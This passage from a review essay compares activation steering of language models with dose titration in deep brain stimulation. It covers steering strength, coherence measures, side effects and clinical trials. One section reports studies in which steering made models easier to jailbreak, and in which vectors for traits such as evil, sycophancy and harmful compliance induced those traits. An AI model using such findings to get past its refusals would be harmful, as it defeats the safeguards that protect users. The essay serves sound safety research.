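| Harmful tendencies, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering towards Marie Curie or the role of a doctor scored 40 to 60 points below prompting. Steering towards double spacing worked, but steering towards capital letters often scored below the unsteered baseline or the prompted one. Bas and Novak argue that steering can strengthen a disposition the model already has but cannot supply the facts needed to play a particular person.

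The evidence for that explanation is mixed. In the strength sweep, stock characters and formatting peaked highest, while personality traits and harmful tendencies peaked lower and declined sooner. This is nearly the reverse of the order in the table, and the paper does not reconcile the two. Only the poor result for public figures appears in both. The researchers also steered at a single layer and acknowledge that another might suit some of these behaviours better.

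The fall in trait scores at high strengths also needs explaining, because the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues predicts that the target concept becomes steadily more likely as α grows, along an S-shaped curve. But the probabilities of most individual words rise and then fall, and words outside the target concept peak earlier than words within it. There can therefore be a range of strengths at which the target words are already likely but the output has not yet narrowed to a handful of them.

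Tests on 11 models mostly produced the S-shaped curve. In the exceptions, a punctuation mark sometimes became the most likely next token, and the output degenerated. This suggests that Bas and Novak's trait scores fall because the text breaks down, since a judge cannot identify a vegan's opinions in repeated fragments. The lower scores do not necessarily mean that the model has moved back towards its usual behaviour.

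Coherence can also collapse over a short range of steering strengths. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a sweep that steered 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B at once. All 313 answers passed a coherence threshold at strength 1, but only 63 passed at strength 3 and only 4 at strength 5. Steps this coarse reveal that there is a limit but not where it is, which is why clinicians who set the dose near the upper threshold refine it in much smaller steps.

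### What coherence measures miss

Different measures of coherence can place the upper limit at different strengths. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) compared a judge model's coherence scores with three standard measures. They calculated perplexity by feeding the steered text back into the unsteered model. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and IFEval, a test of whether a model follows explicit instructions.

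In one study, researchers steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards and away from six traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and helplessness. For every trait in both models, amplifying the trait broke coherence at lower strengths, and more abruptly, than suppressing it. The researchers' explanation is that amplifying an extreme trait moves the model away from the text it normally produces, while suppressing the trait moves it towards a neutral answer.

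The standard measures missed much of the damage. MMLU scores stayed within 0.5% of normal for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths where the model's free-form answers were incoherent. IFEval scores declined modestly, but coherence collapsed at lower strengths. In Qwen, perplexity rose by a similar amount whether steering amplified or suppressed a trait, so it did not reflect the difference between them. In Llama, perplexity followed coherence more closely, though not exactly.

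One likely reason for the MMLU result is that choosing an option requires very little writing, so a model can still do it when it can no longer write a coherent paragraph. Perplexity can miss a loss of coherence because text that repeats the same phrase is easy to predict and can score well. It was a better guide in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), where cross-entropy, from which perplexity is calculated, rose with strength under uniform steering of Qwen3.6-27B, in line with the loss of coherence measured by a judge model.

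Coherence scores also depend on how the judge is told to define coherence. Izawa and colleagues told their judge to count the absence of hallucinations as part of coherence, so steering towards hallucination lowers the score by definition, even if the text is fluent. This cannot account for the results on humour or passion, but it makes the hallucination results hard to compare with the others. Bas and Novak's judge scored coherence as logical consistency and fluency, and penalised hallucinations under relevance, so an average coherence score of 80 does not mean the same thing in both studies.

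Discarding incoherent answers can distort the results as well. Pinto kept only coherent answers when fitting curves to the target effect. In one test of OLMo-2-7B, the effect rose almost to its maximum at strength 30 and fell to about zero at strength 43, while the share of coherent answers dropped from 23% to 1%. The fitted curve put the half-effect strength at 37, beyond the collapse, and implied that the model needed about 20 more units of steering strength when working as an agent than in chat. In the raw measurements, however, the effect crossed the halfway point at a lower strength as an agent than in chat. Pinto excluded this test from the main conclusions, although it would have been the study's largest increase in required strength.

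Even a perfect coherence measure would find only one kind of upper limit, because a fluent and relevant answer can still contain unwanted changes.

### Attempts to widen the window

Using more examples may be the simplest way to widen the window. For a vegan persona, Bas and Novak found that vectors computed from few examples worked best at low strengths, while vectors computed from more examples kept improving as the strength rose and broke down later. They attribute this to reduced noise. The distance between the two sets of activations did not help predict success, since its correlation with the trait score across the 50 behaviours was −0.05.

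Another way is to steer fewer components. An attention block contains many parallel heads, each of which adds its own vector to the residual stream. Izawa and colleagues suspected that steering the whole stream disturbs information unrelated to the trait, so they looked for the heads where the trait arises. They first compared persona vectors before and after each block. In Qwen2.5-7B, the vectors' direction changed sharply after the attention block of layer 20, then stayed almost the same. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same change came at layer 14.

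They then scored each head in that layer by the dot product of its contribution and the persona vector of the whole attention block. In each model, the same three heads stood out for all six traits, and the researchers called them style modulation heads. To test the effect of these heads, they prompted Qwen to adopt a persona and set the outputs of the high-scoring heads to zero. Expression of the persona fell sharply, while coherence and MMLU scores remained stable.

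The researchers compared places to steer by the average trait score each could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or above. For humour in Qwen, steering the residual stream after the feed-forward block scored 17.8, and steering only the three heads scored 60.7. Steering the heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 comparisons for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama.

The three exceptions in Llama all involved amplifying a safety-related trait. For hallucination, steering the heads scored 38.5, compared with 56.3 for steering the residual stream after the attention block. Amplifying these traits through the heads also sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores more. Izawa and colleagues conclude that harmful behaviour is more than a matter of style and involves wider circuits. The method may be harder to apply in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, because similar heads appeared in several layers instead of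 one.

Vu and Nguyen's Angular Steering keeps the intervention in the main stream of activations but replaces addition with rotation. It uses a fixed plane defined by two perpendicular directions of length one. The first, b₁, is the target direction. The second, b₂, comes from the main way in which the target direction varies between layers. If p is the part of the activation h that lies in this plane, then

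h′ = h − p + |p|(cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

The researcher rotates the part of the activation that lies in the plane to a chosen angle θ and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if the activation is (3, 4, 2) and the plane is the first two coordinates, the part in the plane has length 5, and rotating it to θ = 0 gives (5, 0, 2). The overall length is still 5.4. Adding 5 along the first coordinate would instead give (8, 4, 2), with a length of 9.2. After normalisation to length one, the third coordinate would shrink from 0.37 to 0.22 with addition but stay at 0.37 with rotation.

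An angle also ranges only from 0 to 360 degrees, while α has no upper bound. Vu and Nguyen tested their method by changing how readily six models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, refused requests. It worked about as well as addition with a carefully tuned strength, so its advantages are easier tuning and less damage. Accuracy on small versions of six benchmarks stayed close to normal at most angles. The main exception was Qwen2.5-3B, which did worse between 160 and 280 degrees.

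Qwen2.5-7B had a perplexity of 2.6 without steering. Rotation in a fixed plane raised it to at most 2.7 at any angle, but rotation in a plane that depended on the current activation, as it does in ordinary addition, raised it to as much as 33.5. The damage therefore depends on the choice of plane, and rotation alone does not prevent it.

In the two smallest models, rotating every activation often produced incoherent text, some of it in Chinese although the prompts were in English. Rotating only the activations that already pointed towards the target direction gave lower and more stable perplexity. However, the evidence for reduced damage comes from perplexity and benchmarks, and measures of this kind missed early breakdowns in Izawa and colleagues' tests. *Selective Steering* (2026) also reports that Angular Steering, as implemented, does not preserve the activation's length and that this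 makes it less effective.

### Choosing a strength from a table

In this invented example, a researcher chooses a steering strength by testing 100 prompts at six strengths and requiring an average coherence of at least 80.

| Steering strength (invented data) | Target effect, 0–100 | Average coherence, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 90 |
| 2 | 25 | 89 |
| 4 | 50 | 87 |
| 6 | 70 | 81 |
| 8 | 78 | 68 |
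| 10 | 60 | 41 |

Strength 8 has the largest target effect, but the model's output is not coherent enough. Strength 6 meets the coherence requirement and achieves most of the effect, so it looks like the obvious choice.

Now suppose that 10 of the 100 prompts are more fragile than the rest, perhaps because they are unusually long. The same invented data then look like this:

| Steering strength (invented data) | Coherence, 90 ordinary prompts | Coherence, 10 fragile prompts |
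|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 90 | 80 |
| 4 | 89 | 69 |
| 6 | 88 | 18 |
| 8 | 75 | 5 |
| 10 | 45 | 5 |

At strength 6, one prompt in ten produces near-gibberish, but average coherence is still 81 (0.9 × 88 + 0.1 × 18) because coherence on the other 90 prompts has hardly changed. If the researcher also requires a coherence of at least 60 in each group, the strength has to drop to 4, which reduces the target effect from 70 to 50.

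A researcher who could recognise the fragile prompts in advance could avoid most of that loss. If we assume for simplicity that the target effect at each strength is the same in both groups, using strength 6 for the ordinary prompts and 4 for the fragile ones gives an average target effect of 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 50 = 68. Coherence stays at 69 or above in both groups.

An average can hide failures in the target effect too. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about a different behaviour, and measured how far steering shifted the model's preference towards the answer that matched the behaviour. The average shift was in the intended direction, but the preference shifted the opposite way on about a third of the prompts. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending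 on the behaviour.

Suppose steering raises a score by 40 points on two thirds of prompts and lowers it by 20 on the rest. The average gain is 20, and a researcher might take this for a weak but useful effect and increase the strength. If the effects grow in proportion, doubling the strength would raise the average gain to 40 but lower the score on the failing prompts by 40. The remedy is to find a better vector or leave those prompts unsteered. Braun and colleagues found fewer such reversals when the individual examples used to compute the vector gave similar directions, which a researcher can check before steering.

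### One strength for every prompt

Clinicians measure each patient's own thresholds, so they do not face quite the same problem with averages. In the obsessive-compulsive disorder trial, Tyagi and colleagues report an average STN amplitude of 1.56 volts with a spread of 0.82 volts, so giving everyone the average would have suited some patients poorly.

Steering researchers usually choose one strength and apply it to all prompts. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) automates the choice with a binary search between 0 and 10. The procedure tries the midpoint and measures the average coherence of the answers. If coherence is above the target, it searches the upper half of the range, and otherwise the lower half, until the range is narrower than 0.01. Steering methods can then be compared fairly, at the same level of coherence. If the procedure were used as a safeguard, it would have the same weakness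 as the invented example, because with a target of 81 it would choose a strength of about 6.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest searching for the steering strength in two steps. The researcher first finds the highest strength that doesn't cause clear degeneration, such as the model putting nearly all its probability on a few tokens, and then looks within that range for the strongest target effect that keeps the loss of quality below a set limit. This resembles finding the side-effect threshold before choosing a dose. But their theory also predicts that the best strength differs between prompts, so any chosen strength is a compromise unless the system adjusts it while the model runs.

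A steering strength that works in one setting may also be wrong in another. Pinto compared ordinary chat with agent tasks, in which the model is given instructions for using tools and works through several steps. On agent tasks, Gemma 3 12B reached half the full effect at 62% of the strength it needed in chat. Llama 3.1 8B needed about 21% more strength than in chat, but this increase was not statistically clear under a stricter analysis. Qwen2.5-3B showed no clear difference.

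Comparing the settings at a single strength would have been misleading, because in all five cases Pinto examined this way, steering looked stronger in agent tasks at some strengths and weaker at others. Pinto recommends measuring the whole curve again in the setting where people will use the model. Clinics similarly repeat the contact test months after surgery.

Titration has to be adapted for steering, because a patient's thresholds remain informative for some time, whereas a model constantly receives untested prompts. The nearest practical equivalent is to divide prompts into groups, such as short questions, long conversations and agent tasks, and find the strength limits for each. However, unlike clinicians, who have to stop when the patient can tolerate no more, researchers can raise the strength well past the point of collapse.

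Patients can report a bad setting and often lower the stimulation amplitude themselves. Someone who receives a garbled answer from a steered model usually cannot adjust the steering, and may not know that it is the cause.

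## Controlled tests of effects on unrelated behaviours

To find unwanted changes in fluent text, researchers have to compare the steered model with the unsteered one on behaviours they were not trying to alter. The equivalent in deep brain stimulation is to test the same patients with the current on and off, or to switch on the device in only some of the implanted patients.

### A matrix of side effects

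Ong and colleagues, whose forecasts are described in the theory section, first measured the side effects they wanted to predict. They listed 67 behaviours covering general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, emotional support, creative writing and safety, and computed a difference-in-means vector for each in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each model, between 47 and 52 vectors reliably changed their target behaviour. The researchers steered with those vectors and measured the effects on all 67 behaviours.

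For each vector, the researchers found the widest range of strengths at which the text did not degenerate, meaning that the answers did not become too repetitive and their perplexity, as measured by the unsteered model, rose by no more than 20%. At each of five evenly spaced strengths in this range, they generated four answers to each of up to 96 prompts. Some prompts were vague ("Book me a flight"), some asked for help with code, and some sounded harmful but might not be. The procedure required about 128,000 answers per model.

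A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores against steering strength. They averaged the slopes over all prompts and multiplied the result by the width of the strength range. For example, if the empathy score rises by an average of 3 points per unit of strength and the range runs from −0.05 to 0.05, the side effect on empathy is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 points. These numbers form the cross-effect matrix, which has a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

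Steering significantly changed 33% of the other behaviours in Gemma-3-4B and about 50% in the two larger models, or between 22 and 33 side effects per vector. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, measured from the strongest steering against the target behaviour to the strongest steering towards it, so the typical shift from the unsteered model is about half as large. But steering Gemma-3-4B to explain policies clearly raised its initiative score by 1.09 points, and more than a fifth of the significant effects in the two larger models exceeded half a point.

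All of these side effects appeared in text that passed the checks for degeneration, except with three vectors in Gemma-3-4B that the researchers applied slightly too strongly. A researcher who kept the steering strength below the point where the output breaks down would still get these side effects.

Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength, so an arbitrary disturbance of the model does not produce the same effects. But this control covered only six entries of the matrix. The scores' limited agreement with human ratings is a bigger concern. A second judge model from another family ranked the answers almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93, but when one of the researchers rated 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the two agreed well on only four. Agreement was nearly perfect for empathy and for detecting harmful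 intent. For some of the other behaviours, the matrix may reflect how language models use a word like "initiative" more than how people use it.

### One pattern behind many effects

In all three models, a single pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the matrix. Vectors that increased initiative also tended to add examples and step-by-step help, and vectors for minimal answers removed them. A tendency by the judge to reward long answers does not fully explain the pattern, because length explained at most 19% of the variation. Overlapping definitions do not explain it either, because when the judge scored answers from the unsteered models on the same 67 behaviours, the largest pattern explained only 9 to 10% of the variation.

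Anyone steering a model for almost any purpose should therefore check whether it has become more or less talkative. That check would not be enough, because about half of the significant side effects remained mostly intact after the researchers removed the dominant pattern. In the two Gemma models, the pattern accounted for less than half of the effects on the main safety behaviours.

The size of a side effect depended more on which behaviour the researchers measured than on which one they steered. The measured behaviour alone explained 34 to 49% of the variation in size, and the steered behaviour alone explained 5 to 15%. Some behaviours shift easily whichever vector is used. This is one reason cosine similarity predicts side effects so poorly, since the angle between two vectors does not measure how sensitive a behaviour is.

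Another reason is that side effects are asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Of the pairs in which both effects were significant, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

Ong and colleagues' forecast can give different answers for the two directions. But it was right about the direction of its largest predicted effects in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 66 to 75% for plain cosine similarity on its own largest predictions, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The forecast's clearer advantages are its better ranking and its coverage of behaviours for which no working steering vector exists.

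As a safety check, the forecast would miss most large effects. It flagged only 18 to 23% of them, although when it flagged an effect that turned out to be large, it had the direction right at least 90% of the time. Researchers who already have a matrix for their model can do better by checking the behaviours that usually change most. Of the five behaviours this rule ranked highest for a new vector, 42 to 54% were among the most strongly affected, compared with 25 to 34% for the forecast.

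### When refusal weakens

The matrix comes from ordinary prompts, but some side effects appear only when a user tries to get round a model's safeguards. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) divides specificity into three kinds. General specificity means steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means it preserves behaviours closely related to the target. Robust specificity means it still preserves those related behaviours under unusual or hostile conditions.

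In a review of 12 earlier steering papers and benchmarks, eight had checked general specificity, two had checked control specificity at least in part, and none had checked robust specificity.

Their main test concerned over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They used five methods to steer four models to answer such requests. To protect legitimate refusals, they included harmful requests with refusals among the examples used to compute the vectors. They then measured how safely the models responded to plainly harmful requests, with and without a jailbreak (text designed to bypass a model's safeguards).

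The table gives the results for difference in means. Safety scores run from 0 to 100, where 100 means a separate safety model found no harmful answers.

| Model | Harmless requests answered (%), before → after | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 92 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84 → 94 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 100 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
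| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 81 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

Steering produced the intended behaviour with little apparent loss of safety on plain harmful requests, but with jailbreaks, safety fell by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations of model and method. General ability mostly held up. The one clear exception was a vector trained directly on examples, which cut Qwen's accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test from 62% to 33%.

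One of the five methods makes the steering vector perpendicular to the direction for genuine refusal. It tended to lose less safety than the others but still lost 9 to 25 points. This fits the earlier finding that removing overlap does not remove side effects. Goyal and Daumé suggest that jailbreaks make harmful requests look harmless inside the model, so a vector that encourages the model to answer harmless requests also encourages it to answer the disguised harmful ones. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of one layer in one model, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

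The same weakness appeared in a test unrelated to refusal. Goyal and Daumé steered models to follow a supplied document when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The models kept their general abilities and still answered correctly without a document. But steering also made them more susceptible to irrelevant or misleading documents.

Vectors for different behaviours can also affect refusal. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) audited contrastive activation addition in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* and found that steering raised the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 57% or lowered it by up to 50%, depending on the behaviour they steered. They attribute this to overlap between the steering vectors and the directions involved in refusal.

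Ong and colleagues found little support for that explanation. In three versions of the test on Gemma-3-4B, the correlation between a vector's cosine with the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal was 0.01, 0.05 and 0.24. The two results do not directly conflict, because Ong and colleagues scored refusal on ordinary and borderline prompts and did not test jailbreaks. Both results mean that a vector's name is a poor guide to whether it is safe. A low cosine with refusal is not good evidence of safety either, so researchers need to test refusal directly, including under jailbreak attacks.

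### Manner, morals and politics

In *STEERINGSAFETY*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) looked for side effects across a wider range of safety concerns. They used five methods to steer three models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests, hallucinate less or show less social bias. They then tested the models on 17 datasets in seven areas, including reasoning, moral and political judgment, and what they call social behaviours, such as flattering users, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations unnecessarily.

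They summarised the side effects in one number, which they call entanglement:

entanglement = √(average of (score with steering − score without steering)²)

The entanglement measure averages over every dataset outside the steered area, squaring the changes so that increases and decreases don't cancel out. If steering raises one score by 10 points and lowers another by 10, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 10. The measure counts welcome and harmful changes alike, so readers have to look at the individual scores to tell them apart.

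Social behaviours and moral and political judgment changed most, whichever area the researchers steered. Reasoning changed by less than 2%. Most of the papers that Goyal and Daumé reviewed tested only fluency or benchmark performance, where side effects are least likely to appear.

The direction and size of a side effect could also differ between models. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B towards left-leaning answers and Llama 3.1 8B towards right-leaning ones. Steering models to comply with harmful requests made Llama much more willing to agree with toxic statements but had a negligible effect on that willingness in Qwen2.5-7B. Known side effects in one model therefore suggest what to test in another, but the other model still has to be tested.

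Two precautions reduced side effects. By default, Siu and colleagues discarded vectors that changed the model's responses to ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. They also tried conditional steering, which applies the vector only to prompts that resemble the target. For harmful requests, this was as effective as unfiltered steering and had fewer side effects. It worked poorly for bias, probably because questions about bias look much like ordinary prompts, so the steering switched on too often. Even with conditional steering, making Llama contradict its source documents less often also made it more biased and less likely to refuse harmful requests.

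The same intervention can have different effects before and after a model is fine-tuned. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues steered models to reduce social stereotypes. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, which have learned only to predict text, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype.

A single summary score can hide whether a steering vector reduced stereotyping or only replaced irrelevant answers with fair ones. In a hypothetical example, a model gives 50 stereotyped answers, 30 fair answers and 20 irrelevant ones. One vector turns 20 of the stereotyped answers into fair ones. Another turns the 20 irrelevant answers into fair ones and leaves the stereotyped answers unchanged. Both raise the share of fair answers from 30% to 50%, but only the first reduces the number of stereotyped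 answers, from 50 to 30.

Raedler and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning compresses a model's activations into fewer directions, which would bring unrelated behaviours closer together. Whatever the cause, a vector tested on a pretrained model needs new tests on the fine-tuned version that people use.

### Steering during training

In the studies described so far, researchers steered models after training. They can also steer a model during training and switch the steering off before the model is used. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) compared the two approaches in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, and the paper focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The researchers fine-tuned the models on data that produced these traits, sometimes unexpectedly. For example, training on wrong answers to maths problems made a model more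 evil as well as less accurate.

Steering against the traits after training reduced them but lowered the models' scores on MMLU. The researchers then tried what they call preventative steering, which pushes the model towards the unwanted trait during training. This limited the growth of the trait and caused little or no loss on MMLU.

Steering a model towards a trait during training can keep it from learning that trait. For example, if the training data show the trait at level 8 and the model starts at 2, ordinary training adjusts the weights until they supply the missing 6. If a steering vector supplies the 6 during training, the model already matches the data on this trait, so training has no gap to close by changing the weights. When the researchers switch the vector off, the trait returns to 2. Steering after training instead leaves the extra 6 in the weights and subtracts it from every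 answer, along with any side effects the subtraction causes.

*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* measured the side effects of steering when the training data were true. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts about events that occurred after its original training, using 20 differently worded question-and-answer pairs for each. They expected this to increase hallucination, since the model has no earlier basis for either a new fact or an invented one. For each kind of steering, they then chose the strength that returned hallucination to its original level.

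| Version of the model | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 6% |
| Fine-tuned, no steering | 93% |
| Fine-tuned, steered afterwards | 37% |
| Steered during fine-tuning | 79% |

When the two methods reduced hallucination equally, steering after training lowered accuracy by 56 percentage points, compared with 14 for steering during training (preventative steering). Steering after training also substantially reduced MMLU scores, which preventative steering largely preserved. Both methods steered every layer at once, so a gentler method of steering after training might have done less damage.

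Even with harmless, ordinary medical data, preventative steering reduced sycophancy and hallucination from their usual low levels to about zero. It hardly changed MMLU scores, but MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so it cannot show whether the model has become reluctant to commit itself when it answers in its own words.

Preventative steering also needs access to the training process, so it cannot be used to correct a finished model, which is the situation that makes steering attractive.

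### Moving the current within one patient

Deep brain stimulation allows a comparison almost as direct as running a model with and without a vector, because researchers can test the same patient under several settings in one day. Gourisankar, Eisenstein and colleagues did this with 74 people with Parkinson's disease in *Mapping movement, mood, motivation and mentation in the subthalamic nucleus* (2018). They used brain imaging to choose two contacts on each patient's lead, one near the top (dorsal) border of the subthalamic nucleus and one near the bottom (ventral) border. They chose the contacts without knowing which worked better for the patient.

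Each patient had three sessions in random order, one with dorsal stimulation, one with ventral stimulation and one with none. The researchers stimulated one side of the brain and had the patients stop their Parkinson's medication the night before. Neither the patients nor the raters knew which setting was active. Nearly all patients received 2.5 volts, but 14 had side effects at that level and received less.

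Dorsal and ventral stimulation each improved movement by 4.2 points on the standard rating scale, and both improved the patients' ratings of their mood and anxiety. Neither changed the average score on a test of spatial memory or on a test of holding back a response. The effects of the two sites were less distinct than the anatomy suggests, which is that dorsal stimulation should mainly affect movement and ventral stimulation mainly mood.

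Ventral stimulation reduced anxiety by 9.5 points, compared with 6.2 for dorsal stimulation. The difference was barely significant, and was no longer significant when Gourisankar and colleagues excluded patients on lower voltages. They also mapped the exact position of each contact and found that position affected rigidity, tremor and general slowness, but had no significant effect on mood or thinking.

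Patients' results also varied widely around the averages. The standard deviation of the change in anxiety was 16 to 17 points, well above the average improvement, so some patients probably felt more anxious with stimulation. In Braun and colleagues' tests, the effects of steering varied similarly between prompts.

Other controlled studies have produced conflicting results for the ventral site. *Mood Response to Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus* cites an earlier experiment in which ventral but not dorsal stimulation made patients worse at holding back a response. The COMPARE trial, reported in *Cognition and mood in Parkinson's disease in subthalamic nucleus versus globus pallidus* (2009), randomly assigned 52 patients to stimulation of the STN or of the globus pallidus internus (GPi), the other common target in Parkinson's disease. Seven months after surgery, researchers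 tested the patients at the best setting, with ventral stimulation, with dorsal stimulation, and with the device off. Patients felt less happy, less energetic and more confused with ventral stimulation at either target.

Gourisankar and colleagues standardised the dose and used images to choose the contacts, which makes their study the better test of position alone. But their sessions took place within a single day, so they could not detect a change in mood that builds up over weeks.

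### Verbal fluency and the effect of surgery

The most consistent cognitive side effect of deep brain stimulation is a decline in verbal fluency. Clinicians test this by asking patients to name as many words as they can in a limited time, given a first letter or a category such as animals. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation in the Subthalamic Nucleus on Neurocognitive Function* pooled trials that compared subthalamic stimulation with medication. Patients with stimulation scored about 0.84 standard deviations lower on the letter task and 0.41 lower on the category task. Learning and memory declined slightly, by 0.31 standard deviations, and there was no clear change in other areas such as attention or planning.

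*Cognitive and Psychiatric Effects of STN versus GPi Deep Brain Stimulation* combined four randomised trials and found that fluency was slightly worse with STN stimulation than with GPi stimulation, by 0.24 standard deviations.

If stimulation caused the decline in fluency, fluency should recover when the device is off. Atkinson-Clement, Leimbach and Jahanshahi (2019), in *Subthalamic Nucleus Stimulation Does Not Have Any Acute Effects on Verbal Fluency*, tested 31 patients with the device on and off. Stimulation reduced the severity of movement symptoms from 29.8 to 11.7 points but made no difference to the number of words patients produced. Their anxiety, depression and apathy scores did not change significantly either. The researchers waited only half an hour after switching the device off, so a slower effect of stimulation could have persisted.

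*Neuropsychological outcomes from constant current deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Tröster, Jankovic and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial that used a different method to separate the effects of surgery from those of stimulation. All 136 patients had surgery, and the researchers randomly assigned 101 to have the device switched on after a week and 35 to wait three months. Stimulation could not have caused any decline in the second group before activation. The table gives the average scores, adjusted for factors such as age.

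| Fluency test | Device on, before surgery → 3 months | Device still off, before surgery → 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| Words by letter | 10.6 → 9.1 | 10.5 → 9.6 |
| Words by category | 10.6 → 8.7 | 10.2 → 8.8 |
| Switching between categories | 10.4 → 9.2 | 11.4 → 9.5 |

Most of the decline happened without stimulation. On the switching test, patients whose devices were off declined more than those whose devices were on. Tröster and colleagues believe that stimulation adds to the effect of surgery, because the decline in letter fluency was significant only in the group with stimulation. This is weak evidence, since the group without stimulation was much smaller and a direct comparison found no significant difference in fluency between the groups.

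Depression scores improved by 8.7 points with stimulation and by 3.1 without it, and here the difference was significant. Stimulation therefore seems to contribute to the improvement in mood, although patients may feel better simply because they can move more easily.

The COMPARE trial also points to surgery as the cause, because letter fluency in the STN group remained worse than before the operation even with the device off. However, *Worsening of Verbal Fluency After Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (Højlund, Petersen and colleagues, 2016) lists disease progression, reduced medication and electrode position as other possible causes, and *Declining verbal fluency after DBS in Parkinson's disease* (Pennings, Verwijk and colleagues, 2026) still describes the cause as unclear.

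This confusion cannot arise when researchers steer a finished model, but it can with preventative steering, because fine-tuning itself makes lasting changes. The follow-up experiments addressed it as Tröster and colleagues did, by including a model trained without steering. Without the 93% in that row, a reader could not tell how much of the lost accuracy came from steering and how much from training that had failed to teach the facts.

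### What clinics measure and laboratories do not

Clinical trials of deep brain stimulation follow the same patients for longer than steering experiments follow a model, and they use more standard tests. Tröster and colleagues tested attention, memory, language, planning, apathy, disinhibition and depression before surgery, at three months and at a year. *Acute and Chronic Mood and Apathy Outcomes from a Randomized Study*, which followed 30 patients from the COMPARE trial, added rating scales for anxiety, mania and obsessive-compulsive symptoms. The steering experiments in this section each use their own list of behaviours and mostly score answers to separate prompts.

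Long follow-up can change the conclusion. Anxiety improved during Gourisankar and colleagues' one-day test, but in the study of 30 patients it was worse than before surgery at every visit up to a year. That study had no comparison group without surgery, so the disease or changes in medication may have caused the worsening. For a model, the nearest equivalent to long follow-up is a long conversation.

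Clinicians also ask whether a change is large enough to matter. Tröster and colleagues counted the patients who changed by at least one standard deviation, a common threshold for a difference that may matter in practice. After a year, 31 to 43% had declined by at least that much in fluency, depending on the test. Average memory scores had improved significantly, but no patient's score had changed by that much. The patients with large declines in letter fluency were also less satisfied with how well they could communicate.

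Steering research has no agreed threshold of this kind. A shift of 0.2 points on a judge's four-point scale can be statistically significant without anyone knowing whether a user would notice it. Researchers could borrow the clinical method by reporting the share of prompts on which steering changes a behaviour by more than it normally varies between repeated answers to the same prompt, and by asking people to compare steered and unsteered answers without knowing which is which.

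In other respects, the steering experiments go further than any clinical trial could. Ong and colleagues tested about 50 interventions on each model, at five strengths each, and measured every one against the same 67 behaviours, which is more testing than any patient could complete. The clinical trials also measure mood and thinking under standard test conditions, with no counterpart to a jailbreak, whereas Goyal and Daumé found the largest losses when someone was trying to make the model misbehave.

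## Case studies of mood in patients and in models

A case study follows one patient, or a few recorded episodes, closely enough to show what happens each time the dose changes. Some of the most detailed cases in deep brain stimulation concern raised mood. The nearest counterpart in language models is Anthropic's experiments steering Claude models with emotion vectors.

### A mood change on video

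*Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes a 73-year-old man with Parkinson's disease. He had no psychiatric history, although an increase in his medication had once caused hallucinations and hypersexuality. Surgeons implanted a lead in his right STN and, five months later, another in his left. His movement improved so much that his doctors cut his medication by 89%.

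Over the next year he had three episodes of impulsive behaviour, each after clinicians activated contact 1, a low contact on the left lead. In one episode, clinicians trying to control a worsening tremor raised the voltage on the right and switched on contact 1. Fifteen minutes later the patient, who had hardly spoken, was jumping up, flailing his arms and laughing uncontrollably, though he denied feeling euphoric. A lower amplitude helped in the clinic, but he was still impulsive at home and grabbed a waitress in a restaurant. The symptoms stopped after a local neurologist changed the settings again.

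Two weeks later the team repeated the changes one at a time and filmed the result. The patient rated his excitement from 0 to 10 and his mood on a questionnaire where a higher score means a worse mood.

| Step | Mood score | Excitement |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline settings | 51 | 2–3 |
| Right contact 1 raised to 3.5 volts | 43 | 3–4 |
| Left contact 1 added at 2.5 volts | −4 | 5 |
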